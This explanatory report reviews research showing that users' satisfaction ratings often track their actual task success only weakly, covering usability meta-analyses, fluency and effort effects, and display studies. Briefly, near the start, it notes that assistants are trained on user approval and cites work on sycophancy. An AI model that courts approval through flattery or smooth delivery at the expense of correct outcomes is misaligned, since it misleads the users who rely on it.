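# When users prefer the AI assistant that helps them less

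## What approval measures and outcome measures record

An old problem in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, is how to tell whether software is good for its users. Researchers can ask users what they think, or they can measure what users got done, such as whether the answer was right, how long it took, and how much of it they remember a week later. The two methods often agree, but sometimes people enjoy a tool, find it easy and think it saved them time when they were slower, or wrong more often, than they would have been with the alternative.

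With AI assistants, disagreement between user approval and outcomes has wider consequences. Companies use customers' approval to decide which version of an assistant to release and to train the next one. Organisations also rely on people to check the work of AI systems, and a person can feel in control of that checking while missing errors. This report therefore separates two kinds of evidence. *User approval* is any favourable judgement by the user, such as a high rating, a thumbs-up, a preference for one system over another, or a wish to use a system again. An *outcome measure* records what the user achieved, without relying on the user's opinion.

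### Usability and its three parts

The common definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed in 2023 and left in force. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Usability is a result of use, so the same assistant can be highly usable for a lawyer and barely usable for her client.

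Someone might want an assistant's help buying a birthday present for her nephew. The present has to cost under $40, suit a nine-year-old and arrive by Friday.

Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals", which here means whether the present meets all three conditions. Efficiency is "resources used in relation to the results achieved", or the minutes, messages and mental effort she spent compared with what she got. Choosing the wrong present in five minutes is quick but not efficient. Satisfaction is the extent to which her physical, mental and emotional responses to using the assistant meet her needs and expectations. Two shoppers who spend the same time on the same present can therefore differ in satisfaction if their expectations differ.

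ISO adds that users may be unaware of an error they have made. If the shopper overlooked that the parcel is due on Saturday, her effectiveness has already suffered, but her satisfaction won't fall until the weekend. Researchers who study such tasks therefore record both. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examined shopping with Rufus, Amazon's assistant. It counted a task as a success if the chosen product met set conditions such as the budget and the occasion, and it collected separate ratings of satisfaction, trust, usability, helpfulness and mental load.

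Equally effective sessions can also differ in efficiency. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, compared sessions in which people planned trips with an AI agent. They estimated the effort each session took by adding the amount of text the user wrote to half the amount the agent produced for the user to read. Among the sessions with the best plans, the one that took the most effort took about 70 times as much as the one that took the least.

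### Four things that "users liked it" can mean

Approval can be measured by asking users to choose between two tools. Their choice shows which tool they prefer, but not by how much or why, and they must have seen both to make it. *Current practice in measuring usability* (Hornbæk, 2006) reviewed 180 studies from leading HCI journals and conferences and found that 22% included some measure of preference.

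Users may instead have rated their satisfaction with one tool on its own. The tool with the highest ratings may not be the one users pick when they choose between tools. Hornbæk examined a comparison of five interfaces in which the order changed depending on whether people ranked the five by liking or rated how much they liked each.

Perceived ease is the user's judgement of how little effort a task took. Researchers have classified it under both efficiency and satisfaction, and Hornbæk places it on the border between them, but either way it is based on the user's impression. A task can feel easy because the tool handled the hard part well, or because the user never noticed that there was a hard part.

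Perceived performance is the user's belief about how well or how fast they did. It is the easiest of these judgements to mistake for an outcome measure because both concern performance. Hornbæk found this mistake in a study of customised versions of Microsoft Word. The researchers had users rate their own ability to learn the features, then reported in their abstract that participants "were better able to learn with our prototype", which self-ratings cannot establish. People can form this kind of belief before they use the tool. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants worked with a computer mouse that the researchers described as having AI support. The description raised how well people expected to do but did not improve their measured results.

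Imai and colleagues found that users' ratings were strongly correlated with one another within each of their two datasets. Users who call a tool pleasant, easy, useful and fast may therefore be reporting one general impression rather than four separate judgements. They also found that the ratings were not a reliable substitute for measuring quality against cost.

### The usual instruments

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a ten-statement questionnaire that Brooke developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment (*SUS*, 1995). Right after a session, users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Five statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and five are unfavourable. Each answer contributes 0 to 4 points, with the unfavourable statements reversed, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. The average score is 68, according to UXPA's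 *SUStisfied?*. The statements cover several kinds of approval, including a wish to use the system often, perceived ease and confidence, but none covers whether the user's work was correct.

Brooke had good reason to measure attitudes, which are easier to compare across products than effectiveness is. Any measure of effectiveness depends on the task. Counting error-free letters might suit a word processor but would make no sense for software that controls a chemical plant. Attitudes are also quick to collect, and Brooke wanted something that tired and possibly frustrated testers would finish.

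The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload as the user experiences it. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on six scales from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, described in NASA's manual, they also pick which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight in the average. Many researchers now skip this step and take a plain average, called the "raw TLX". *Just Like This* (2026), a study of hand gestures in graphics software, describes this as the more common choice in recent work. The index is widely used in human-computer interaction research. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used it at CHI, a major conference in the field, between 2006 and 2024.

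On the TLX performance scale, users rate how successful they *think* they were, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (failure), so believing they succeeded lowers their total score. Suppose a user would have rated her performance 60 if she had known about her mistakes, but rates it 0 because she didn't notice them. Missing them lowers her raw TLX by 10 points and makes the task look less demanding.

Chat assistants commonly collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) saw these as a quick vote on whether a response was helpful or relevant, and some didn't use them when the problem seemed more serious. Few users click either button. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, compared with more than 10,000 cases in which users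 repeated their request. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a tool for programmers, clicked a thumb on about 0.6% of turns. The users who do click are self-selected. Roughly three quarters of the thumbs that users of the assistant Claude gave in late 2024 were positive, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns against treating such figures as representative of ordinary use.

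In a side-by-side vote, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. This makes the answers easy to compare, but Hong and colleagues point out that people normally work with one answer at a time.

Companies use these signals as product metrics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials in which a small number of users try a new model while staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Developers also train assistants on approval, often through a reward model that learns to predict which answers people will approve of. They then use its scores to train the assistant.

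### Who decides what counts as success

Outcome measures in HCI include the share of tasks that users complete, the errors they make, what they later recall, the time they take, and the quality of their work as judged by experts. In Hornbæk's sample, 57% of studies timed the task, but 22% neither measured effectiveness nor held it constant, and only 4% had experts assess the results. A study that measures only time and satisfaction doesn't show whether users got the task right.

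Outcome measures also have a weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as success, and that may not be what the user wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, with other AI models playing the users. These simulated users rated their satisfaction when the agent reported back, and again after checking the site. On failed tasks the average fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5, which is a fair argument for checking. But some users had asked only for a draft, or to review the work before the agent submitted anything. When the agent correctly stopped short, 62% of them judged the job done, but satisfaction dropped to 1.86 after the check showed that the website hadn't changed. The agent had followed the request but was judged against the original goal. Simulated users are poor evidence of how people feel, but the same mismatch can arise with any fixed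 test of success.

Time is just as open to interpretation. Most studies treat less time as better, but Hornbæk also describes a study of a puzzle game in which the researcher took playing for the full half hour as a sign of motivation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares more about whether users leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent. The company also tracks whether users return each day, week or month. Returning is a form of approval, and people return to tools that are pleasant as well as tools that work.

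In a hypothetical test, forty people each answer ten questions about what a home insurance policy covers, and the tester has the correct answers. Twenty people use assistant A, which answers directly, and the other twenty use assistant B, which points to the relevant clause and leaves the user to draw the conclusion.

| Average per user | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
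| Correct answers, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Time, in minutes | 10 | 15 |

A has better ratings and takes less time, but B's users get more answers right. A also leads on correct answers per minute, 0.7 to 0.6, but that measure treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. Users may have to spend time correcting their mistakes later. A's users make three mistakes and B's make one, so A saves time overall if each mistake takes less than two and a half minutes to correct, and B does if each takes more. A mistaken belief about flood cover could take much longer than that to correct.

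Hornbæk objects to combined scores because they carry a weighting that nobody has argued for. Imai and colleagues put quality and cost on a common scale, combine them with equal weight, and then rerun the analysis with other weights to check whether the findings hold. This is more careful, though someone still has to choose the range of weights. Assistant A helps less if the user needs to know what the policy covers, but it may well help more if the user wants a rough idea before phoning the insurer.

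### Reading the comparisons

The insurance test is a *between-subjects* experiment, in which each person uses one assistant and the tester compares the groups. The groups may differ by chance, so such studies need many participants and assign them at random. In a *within-subjects* experiment each person uses both assistants, as in *Just Like This*, where participants filled in the TLX after each of three conditions. The tester can then compare each person's own results, so fewer participants can be enough. But people learn from the first round and tire by the last, so testers vary the order. The design also affects what approval means, because people who have used only A rate it without knowing what B would have shown them.

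Whether a gap of two correct answers is large depends on how much individual scores vary. A *standardised effect size* divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread among individuals. If the standard deviation in the insurance test is two answers, the effect size is 1.0, and the average user of B does better than about 84% of A's users, provided the scores follow a bell curve. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the effect size has no unit, researchers can compare effects measured in minutes with effects measured in rating points.

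A *correlation coefficient* describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent tendency) to 1 (both always rise together). In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read transcripts of people using an assistant for recipes and home repairs, and rated each conversation as they thought the user would. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* says that reviews of usability studies have found average correlations between satisfaction and measured performance ranging from about 0.2 to 0.6.

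Even a strong correlation between user satisfaction and correct answers doesn't show which of two tools is better. Within each tool's user group, people with more correct answers could be more satisfied, yet tool A's users could still be more satisfied on average than tool B's while getting fewer answers right.

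## How closely satisfaction tracks performance in usability studies

Designers often judge a system by asking users whether they like it. In *Performance vs. Preference*, Bailey (1993) linked this habit to the business maxim that the customer is always right, and thought it a mistake. He reviewed earlier studies in which people performed well with systems they disliked, or badly with systems they liked. In two newer studies, designers' own preferences also didn't match how well people performed with the interfaces. He advised designers to treat performance and preference as separate goals and work on one of them, since a project rarely has time for both.

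Bailey's cases show that preference and performance can diverge, but not how often they do. In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy reviewed 57 published studies and found that people preferred the system they performed better with in about three quarters of cases. They concluded that a team choosing by opinion alone has "a reasonably large chance of success", but warned of "many cases in which users prefer systems that are measurably worse for them". Pittas (2002), in *Usability Must Die*, copied this passage into a mailing-list discussion.

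Agreement in three quarters of cases is a real improvement on the half expected by chance, but one wrong choice in four is still a lot. The count also ignores the size of the differences, because Nielsen and Levy worked from published papers, which rarely gave enough statistics to calculate it. So a study whose users slightly preferred a slightly slower system counted the same as one whose users strongly preferred a system that doubled their errors.

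In *Measuring Usability: Are Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Satisfaction Really Correlated?* (2000), Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk had 87 people solve 20 tasks that involved searching for information about programming problems. They found a negligible correlation between the time people took and the quality of their solutions. This result doesn't show how either relates to satisfaction, but it complicates the idea that satisfaction tracks "performance", because the fast users and the accurate users may be different people. They also examined papers from the CHI conference, found no general correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and recommended measuring all three. They suspected that the links grow weaker as tasks become more complex.

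### Raw data from 73 studies

By this point the evidence was a count of published results on one side and mainly a single experiment on the other. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law wanted to replace both with correlations they had calculated themselves. HCI papers rarely report how their measures correlate, so they had to ask other people for their data.

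Hornbæk and Law started from the 2,090 full papers that eight HCI journals and conferences published between 2003 and 2005. Of these, 386 reported at least two suitable measures of people using an interactive system. They requested data for all 386 and got 184 replies. Fifty-one researchers declined, some because of ethics rules, others because they had lost the data or had no time to find it. The other 133 agreed to share, and 92 of those sent something. Hornbæk and Law discarded 19 datasets that were incomplete, unsuitable in format or unclear in method, and kept 73, or 19% of the candidates. Researchers who keep their data in order and share it may run different studies from those who don't, and it's hard to guess which way that would bias the results.

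The average study had 32 participants. Of the 73 studies, 34 used simple physical tasks such as pointing and clicking, 25 used rule-based tasks such as navigating a set of pages, and 14 used problem-solving tasks. Hornbæk and Law calculated the correlations within each study at the finest level the data allowed. They could usually compare time and errors for each person on each task, but satisfaction only for each person with each interface. They then averaged the correlations across studies, giving larger studies more weight, and set the signs so that a positive correlation always means that better results on one measure go with better results on the other.

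The average correlation was 0.247 between effectiveness and efficiency (54 studies), 0.196 between efficiency and satisfaction (45 studies), and 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction (39 studies). The margins of error are about 0.06 either way, so all three correlations are above zero, but they are small. The weakest, between effectiveness and satisfaction, matters most to anyone who hopes to learn from users' approval whether they got the right answer. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, and for these two measures that share is less than 3%.

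The same link looks more substantial when expressed as error rates. In the studies that recorded both errors and preference, error rates were about 13% with the interface people preferred and 18% with the others. In studies that recorded time, the preferred interface was about 20% faster. A user's preference is therefore better than chance at predicting which interface they perform better with.

Perceived performance ought to track actual performance better than satisfaction does, since both concern the same thing. In six studies that asked people how accurate they thought they had been, the correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.22 but ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. In five studies that asked about speed, the average was 0.30, with two negative results. Neither average was statistically distinguishable from zero, and Hornbæk and Law concluded that users' perceptions generally don't correlate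 with objective measures of the same thing. That conclusion is a little stronger than their numbers support. Both averages are higher than the 0.164 for effectiveness and satisfaction, and with only five or six studies, even a useful correlation could fail to reach statistical significance. The variation between studies is more informative than the averages. People's sense of their accuracy can match it closely in one setting and run opposite to it in another, and a researcher can't tell which is happening without measuring accuracy.

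Hornbæk and Law also tested the suspicion about complex tasks, but none of the three correlations changed reliably between simple, medium and demanding tasks. The kind of measure did make a difference. Most studies counted errors or completed tasks. Six assessed the quality of the result or had an expert judge it, and none of those found a significant correlation between effectiveness and efficiency. The average correlation across the six was −0.039.

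Hornbæk and Law found a similar pattern when they separated two kinds of error. Errors along the way, such as clicking the wrong link before finding the right one, had a correlation of 0.441 with efficiency. For errors in the finished result, such as a new bug in edited code, the correlation was only 0.155. Part of the reason is that many pointing experiments end a task only when the user hits the target, so every miss adds time, whereas a bug that the programmer never notices doesn't lengthen the test. These comparisons are between two outcome measures, and six studies are few, but they suggest that simple tests make the parts of usability look more closely linked than they are in work where quality is hard to judge.

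Hornbæk and Law gave two readings of their results and didn't choose between them. On the "half empty" reading, the correlations are too low to be of much practical use, and reducing usability to one number loses important information. On the "half full" reading, the correlations are surprisingly consistent, with between 80% and 90% of the studies finding a positive one across very different interfaces, tasks and methods. Both readings are fair, but they suit different purposes. The consistency is encouraging for a researcher who wants to know whether good design tends to please people. But a manager who has only satisfaction scores can't rely on them to judge whether users completed their work correctly, because a correlation can be positive in nearly every study and still be too weak for that.

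### Ratings given straight after a task

Kindlund and Sauro reported in 2005 that satisfaction and task completion correlated at about 0.5, roughly three times the correlation Hornbæk and Law found between satisfaction and effectiveness. Hornbæk and Law offered several explanations for the difference, including that the earlier data came from only 129 people and that those people rated their satisfaction after every task rather than once or twice in a session.

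For *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), Sauro and Lewis asked colleagues in industry for the results of ordinary usability tests, which companies run often but seldom publish. They obtained 97 datasets from 90 tests, covering 2,286 users and products such as printers, websites and accounting software. Typical tasks were filing an expense report or putting paper in a printer. Half the tests had ten users or fewer.

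Ratings tracked performance much more closely when users gave them right after a task than at the end of the whole test. Ratings right after a task had an average correlation of 0.51 with completing it, −0.47 with the time it took and −0.44 with the number of errors. The last two are negative because users tended to give lower ratings when they took longer or made more errors. For ratings at the end of the test, the same correlations were 0.24, −0.25 and −0.16. These are close to what Hornbæk and Law had found, so the two groups disagree much less than one would think from their headline numbers.

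Sauro and Lewis suggested why a rating given at the end of a session carries less information about the tasks than one given right after a task. A user who has just filed an expense report is still thinking about that task when she rates it. At the end of the session she answers broader questions, such as whether she would like to use the system often, and her answer may draw on the brand, earlier experience with the product or the last thing that happened. In Sauro and Lewis's data the two ratings had a correlation of 0.64, so they overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

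The correlation also depends on how researchers group the data. When Sauro and Lewis treated every attempt by every user as a separate observation, satisfaction and completion had a correlation of 0.42. When they averaged the users on each task and compared the tasks, it rose to 0.68. One person's rating depends on her mood, her patience and how generously she uses a five-point scale. Averaging the ratings of ten people evens out some of these differences, so the result better reflects how hard the task was.

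Nearly all of the tests behind that higher figure involved a single product, so the correlation shows that ratings can identify the parts of a product that give people trouble, which helps whoever has to fix it. It provides little evidence that ratings can identify the better of two products.

In the 325 cases with a full set of measures, Sauro and Lewis found that all five correlated in the expected direction and that a single combined score would keep about 54% of their variation. They took this as support for combining the measures when a company has to pick one product, a conclusion Hornbæk and Law had resisted. But their analysis also sorted the measures into two groups, one with completion, time and errors and the other with the two satisfaction ratings. These groups roughly correspond to outcomes and approval, so a combined score hides any disagreement between the two.

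Individual attempts show more clearly what a correlation of about 0.5 looks like in practice. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy* analyzes an enlarged version of the database, with 19,576 attempts at 677 tasks. Users failed in 5,594 attempts (29%). They gave the highest possible rating in 14% of those failures, and at least 70% of the maximum in about a third. Sauro thinks a major reason is that users don't always know they have failed.

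He also looked at how well ratings predicted task success. Of the users who gave the top rating, 83% had completed the task, only 12 percentage points above the 71% success rate for all attempts. The lowest rating was far more informative in this data, since only 22% of those attempts succeeded, 49 points below the overall rate.

### Individual users and whole designs

Nielsen and Levy's three quarters and Hornbæk and Law's 0.164 are on different scales, which makes them hard to compare. One is a rate of agreement and the other a correlation. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution (roughly, each has a bell curve and they are related along a straight line), there is an exact conversion. Pick two users at random. The probability that the more satisfied of the two is also the more effective is

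1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

The derivation starts by subtracting one user's satisfaction from the other's, and doing the same for effectiveness. Both differences average zero over many pairs, and they have the same correlation *r* as the original measures. The more satisfied user is also the more effective one when the two differences have the same sign. After scaling, the difference in satisfaction is a standard normal number *U*, and the difference in effectiveness is *rU* + √(1 − *r*²)*V*, where *V* is a standard normal number independent of *U*.

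The pair (*U*, *V*) is a point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The difference in satisfaction is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and the difference in effectiveness is positive on one side of another such line, at an angle of arccos(*r*) to the first. The two measures disagree only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(*r*)/π of the full circle. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the formula. The measures agree half the time when they are uncorrelated, because the lines are at right angles, and always agree when they are perfectly correlated, because the lines coincide.

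| Approval and outcome | Correlation | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and effectiveness (Hornbæk and Law) | 0.164 | 55% |
| Rating at the end of the test and task completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.24 | 58% |
| Rating after each task and task completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.51 | 67% |
| Correlation needed for three-quarters agreement | 0.71 | 75% |

Task completion is yes-or-no and doesn't follow a bell curve, so the figures in the two middle rows are approximate. The gap between 55% and 75% is still too large to be explained by rounding. At a correlation of 0.164, using satisfaction to pick which of two people did better work is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

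The two results can both be right. Hornbæk and Law's figure mainly concerns individuals, since each data point is one person's results with one interface, while Nielsen and Levy compared designs, using the average performance and average opinion of everyone who tried each one. A user may be satisfied because she is easily pleased, and effective because she is good at the task, and neither has much to do with the design. Averaging over a group removes much of this variation.

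A simple model shows how averaging over users can strengthen the link between satisfaction and effectiveness. Suppose the quality of the design accounts for 16.4% of the variation in each measure. The rest comes from differences between individuals, and the differences that affect satisfaction are unrelated to those that affect effectiveness. The correlation among individuals is then 0.164. But if a dozen people try each design, the designs' average scores have a correlation of about 0.70, and the more satisfying of two designs is also the more effective one about 75% of the time. A weak correlation among individuals and a fairly strong one among designs therefore need no special explanation. However, the model overstates how well satisfaction tracks effectiveness, because it leaves out any feature that pleases nearly everyone while making them slower or less accurate. Averaging over more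 users would not remove the effect of such a feature.

Nielsen and Levy's own data fit the formula less well. According to Sauro, they also reported a correlation of 0.44 between measured performance and stated preference, which would imply agreement in about 65% of pairs rather than 75%. One possible reason is that researchers often test a new design against the one it should replace. If the new design tends to win on both performance and preference, the two measures will agree more often than the correlation alone implies. If so, a team choosing between two polished designs of similar quality might see less agreement than in the published studies.

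Later evidence about whole designs agrees with the 1994 count. In 2012, the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group compared satisfaction and performance across 298 designs. Research Collective's *performance vs preference* describes the result as a positive correlation with a meaningful number of exceptions, including designs that users liked but performed poorly with. MeasuringU's *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale* likewise concludes that, on aggregated data, questionnaires such as the SUS track major differences in task performance. They may still fail to separate two decent products, even if they can tell a good product from a terrible one.

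In *Getting the Complete Picture with Usability Testing* (2006), Bailey describes two websites that he tested before and after a redesign. Satisfaction, measured by the average SUS score, improved along with task success on both. On one site, correct tasks rose from 65% to 73% and the SUS score from 63 to 73. On the other, correct tasks rose from 60% to 76% and the SUS score from 40 to 56. But when Bailey compared the 21 individual users in a fifth test, he found no reliable correlation between satisfaction, time and the number of correct answers.

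Bailey took this as a sign that the three measures capture somewhat independent things, but his test was too small to settle the matter. With 21 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a true correlation of 0.16 or 0.25 would normally go undetected. His figures also show that comparing satisfaction scores between products can give a misleading picture of how well their users perform. After the redesigns, users of the second site got slightly more tasks right than users of the first, 76% against 73%, but rated their site 17 points lower on the SUS. The tasks and probably the users were different, so this doesn't show that the second site was better.

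### When the preferred design did worse

How fast a lookup method feels can differ considerably from its measured speed. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (Raghavan and Perlman, 2000) compared four ways for people to find answers: a website with links between related items, a website with keyword search, cross-referenced paper documents, and paper documents with an index. Accuracy was nearly the same with all four, between 76% and 78%.

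| Method | Average time, in seconds | Speed rating afterwards | Usability rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked website | 83.3 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Keyword search | 106.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Cross-referenced paper | 121.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Indexed paper | 104.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Users gave the linked website the best ratings, and it was also the fastest. But they rated keyword search much faster than indexed paper, although keyword search took two seconds longer. They also rated cross-referenced paper slightly better than indexed paper for both speed and usability, although cross-referenced paper took about 17 seconds longer. This second reversal is less certain because the difference in ratings is small compared with the uncertainty in them. A company that had collected only ratings would have concluded that putting the documents online with a search box had saved its staff time.

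Raghavan and Perlman also asked people during the experiment how confident they were in their answers. People were more confident when they were right, and less confident with cross-referenced paper, which gave them trouble, than with indexed paper (an average of 8.3 compared with 8.9). Their ratings in the final questionnaire no longer reflected that trouble. Sauro and Lewis later found the same advantage for early ratings in industry data. The final ratings also matched the designer's guesses about which methods would be fast, so they would have confirmed a mistaken prediction.

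A smaller experiment shows that individuals can misjudge what suits them even when the group as a whole may not. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, had 12 people look up customers' account numbers by typing a command, clicking through a two-level menu or scrolling a list. The menu was the fastest, but five people rated the list best. All 12 rated the command line last, and it did perform worst. People who knew more kinds of software gave ratings that matched their performance better, though the sample is too small to establish this firmly.

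Most metro maps use only horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. *Objective versus Subjective Measures of Paris Metro Map Usability* (Roberts, Newton and colleagues, 2013) compared the official Paris map, which follows this convention, with one drawn entirely in curves. People planned complex journeys faster with the curved map. By Roberts's account, however, their planning performance did not correlate with how usable they rated a map or which one they chose. Many said afterwards that they had suspected the curved map was easier but rejected it because it seemed an unfamiliar or improper way to draw a map.

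In Roberts and colleagues (2016), *Radi(c)al Departures*, people planned journeys with a conventional map and with one made of concentric circles. They performed worse overall with the circular map and also rated it poorly, so ratings matched performance for the design as a whole. Many individuals nonetheless preferred whichever map was worse for them. Roberts, Ng and Baruela (2025) gave 60 volunteers a simpler task, choosing the faster of two marked routes. The circular map again got lower ratings, but decision times did not differ significantly. Whether users' dislike of the circular map matched their performance therefore depended on the task.

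Roberts, in *Us Versus Them*, accepts that people may be poor judges of their own performance, but suggests that planning time may also be the wrong thing to measure. A passenger who takes the same line to work every day gains little from a map that helps her plan a journey with three changes more quickly, and may reasonably care more about finding her station or recognising the map at a glance. If so, some of the disagreement between preference and performance arises because researchers are timing a task that users don't much care about. This defence of users' preferences works for the metro maps, where choosing the less efficient map adds some planning time. It is much less persuasive for the failed tasks in Sauro's database that users gave top ratings, because those users were trying to complete the task and often didn't know they had failed.

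## Why a less helpful tool can feel better to use

Users who fail a task and still call it easy have usually judged it by something other than the result. They may not know the result yet, or may not know enough to recognise a bad one. They can still judge by how hard they had to think, how smoothly the task went, what the tool looked like and who gave it to them. People rely on these clues because they are often useful, but each can make a less helpful tool seem better.

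### Effort mistaken for failure

People generally dislike thinking hard and prefer to avoid it. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies that used a NASA method and found this across a wide range of tasks and participants, according to *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

This dislike could lower satisfaction even among users who knew exactly how well they had done. Effort can also change what people believe about their performance. A student who is stuck on a physics problem notices that she is slow and confused, and concludes that she isn't learning. She is often right, because a bad explanation can also leave her slow and confused, but she is wrong when the struggle itself produces the learning. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles that make practice slower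 and more error-prone but help people remember more later. Recalling a chapter from memory, for example, is harder than rereading it, but people generally retain more.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared easy and effortful teaching in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and a lecture on fluids, and the other had a lecture on static equilibrium and an active class on fluids, so all 149 students experienced both kinds of teaching. Everyone received the same handouts, with sample problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before they saw the solution.

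At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials. After active classes, students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after lectures, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class did better than roughly two thirds of those in the lecture. The students still had a stronger wish for all their physics courses to be taught as lectures.

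The researchers later interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. None complained about working in groups, so dislike of group work is a less likely explanation. Students who already knew more physics also judged their learning more accurately, so beginners may misjudge theirs partly because they don't know enough to tell how they are doing.

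Evidence from other classrooms is mixed. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classrooms with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classrooms with a lot of it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which students also experienced both methods, found that students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning, but academically stronger and weaker students reacted in much the same way, which is some evidence against that explanation.

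### Smooth delivery

People who can follow an explanation easily tend to feel that they have understood it. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*. It is a reasonable clue that they have understood, since people find familiar subjects easier to follow, but a good speaker can make difficult material pleasant to listen to without making it easier to remember.

In 2013, Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two videos of the same lecture. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke confidently. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the confident version believed they had learned more, but the two groups had learned the same amount.

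Witherby and Carpenter, in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, repeated the comparison with a 22-minute online lecture. The slides and script were identical, but in one version the narrator hesitated, said "um" and stumbled over words. The 112 students in the analysis predicted their scores and rated the instructor before taking a 20-question test. As before, those who heard the fluent version thought they had learned more and rated the teaching as more effective, but their scores were no better. Contrary to what Witherby and Carpenter had expected, students watching at home did not lose interest in the awkward version and learn less from it.

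A second experiment also varied the picture quality, which affected neither ratings nor learning, so not every annoyance lowers ratings the way a halting voice does. Students may have blamed the teacher for a halting voice but the technology for a blurry picture. Witherby and Carpenter also describe a study by Sanchez and Khan in which students learned equally well from a native English speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent who gave the same lectures, but rated the native speaker as the better teacher.

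Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. The effect on learning is less settled, because Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* that a lecturer's delivery can also affect how much students learn.

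In most of these experiments the fluent lecture was no worse than the awkward one, so fluency raised approval without changing the outcome. Fluency favours the less helpful option only when that option is also the smoother one, as it was at Harvard. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers took that rating into account, whether the class was active or a lecture no longer affected how much students felt they had learned. They treated the rating as a measure of fluency because students in interviews explained "effective" mainly in terms of clarity, organisation and flow. But the rating is also a form of approval, and people who rate one thing favourably tend to rate others favourably too.

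### Attractive and realistic displays

People often form an opinion of a screen before using it. In Kurosu and Kashimura's *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (1995), 26 designers, engineers and secretaries each arranged the same keys and displays on a cash machine screen. Then 252 students rated how beautiful and how easy to use each layout looked. Layouts that looked more beautiful also tended to look easier to use, with a correlation of 0.589 between the two ratings.

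Kurosu and Kashimura also checked the layouts against seven rules that interface designers believed would make the machine quicker or safer to use, such as putting the cancel key far from the number keys to prevent accidental presses. Six of the rules had little or only a modest connection with how usable a layout looked, but arranging the number pad like a telephone's had a coefficient of 0.730. Students apparently recognised a familiar keypad but gave little weight to less obvious features. None of them used the machine, so the experiment measured only first impressions and can't show that the beautiful layouts worked worse. Tidiness might also make a layout both more beautiful and actually easier to use.

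In studies for the US Navy, described in *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) compared displays that marked ships and aircraft with small, realistic 3D models and displays that used flat military symbols. Users preferred the models and expected them to help, but were consistently better at identifying objects from the symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, and so do small models of them, whereas the symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart. A model also makes direction hard to read, because an aircraft flying level towards the southeast can appear to point the same way as one descending towards the east.

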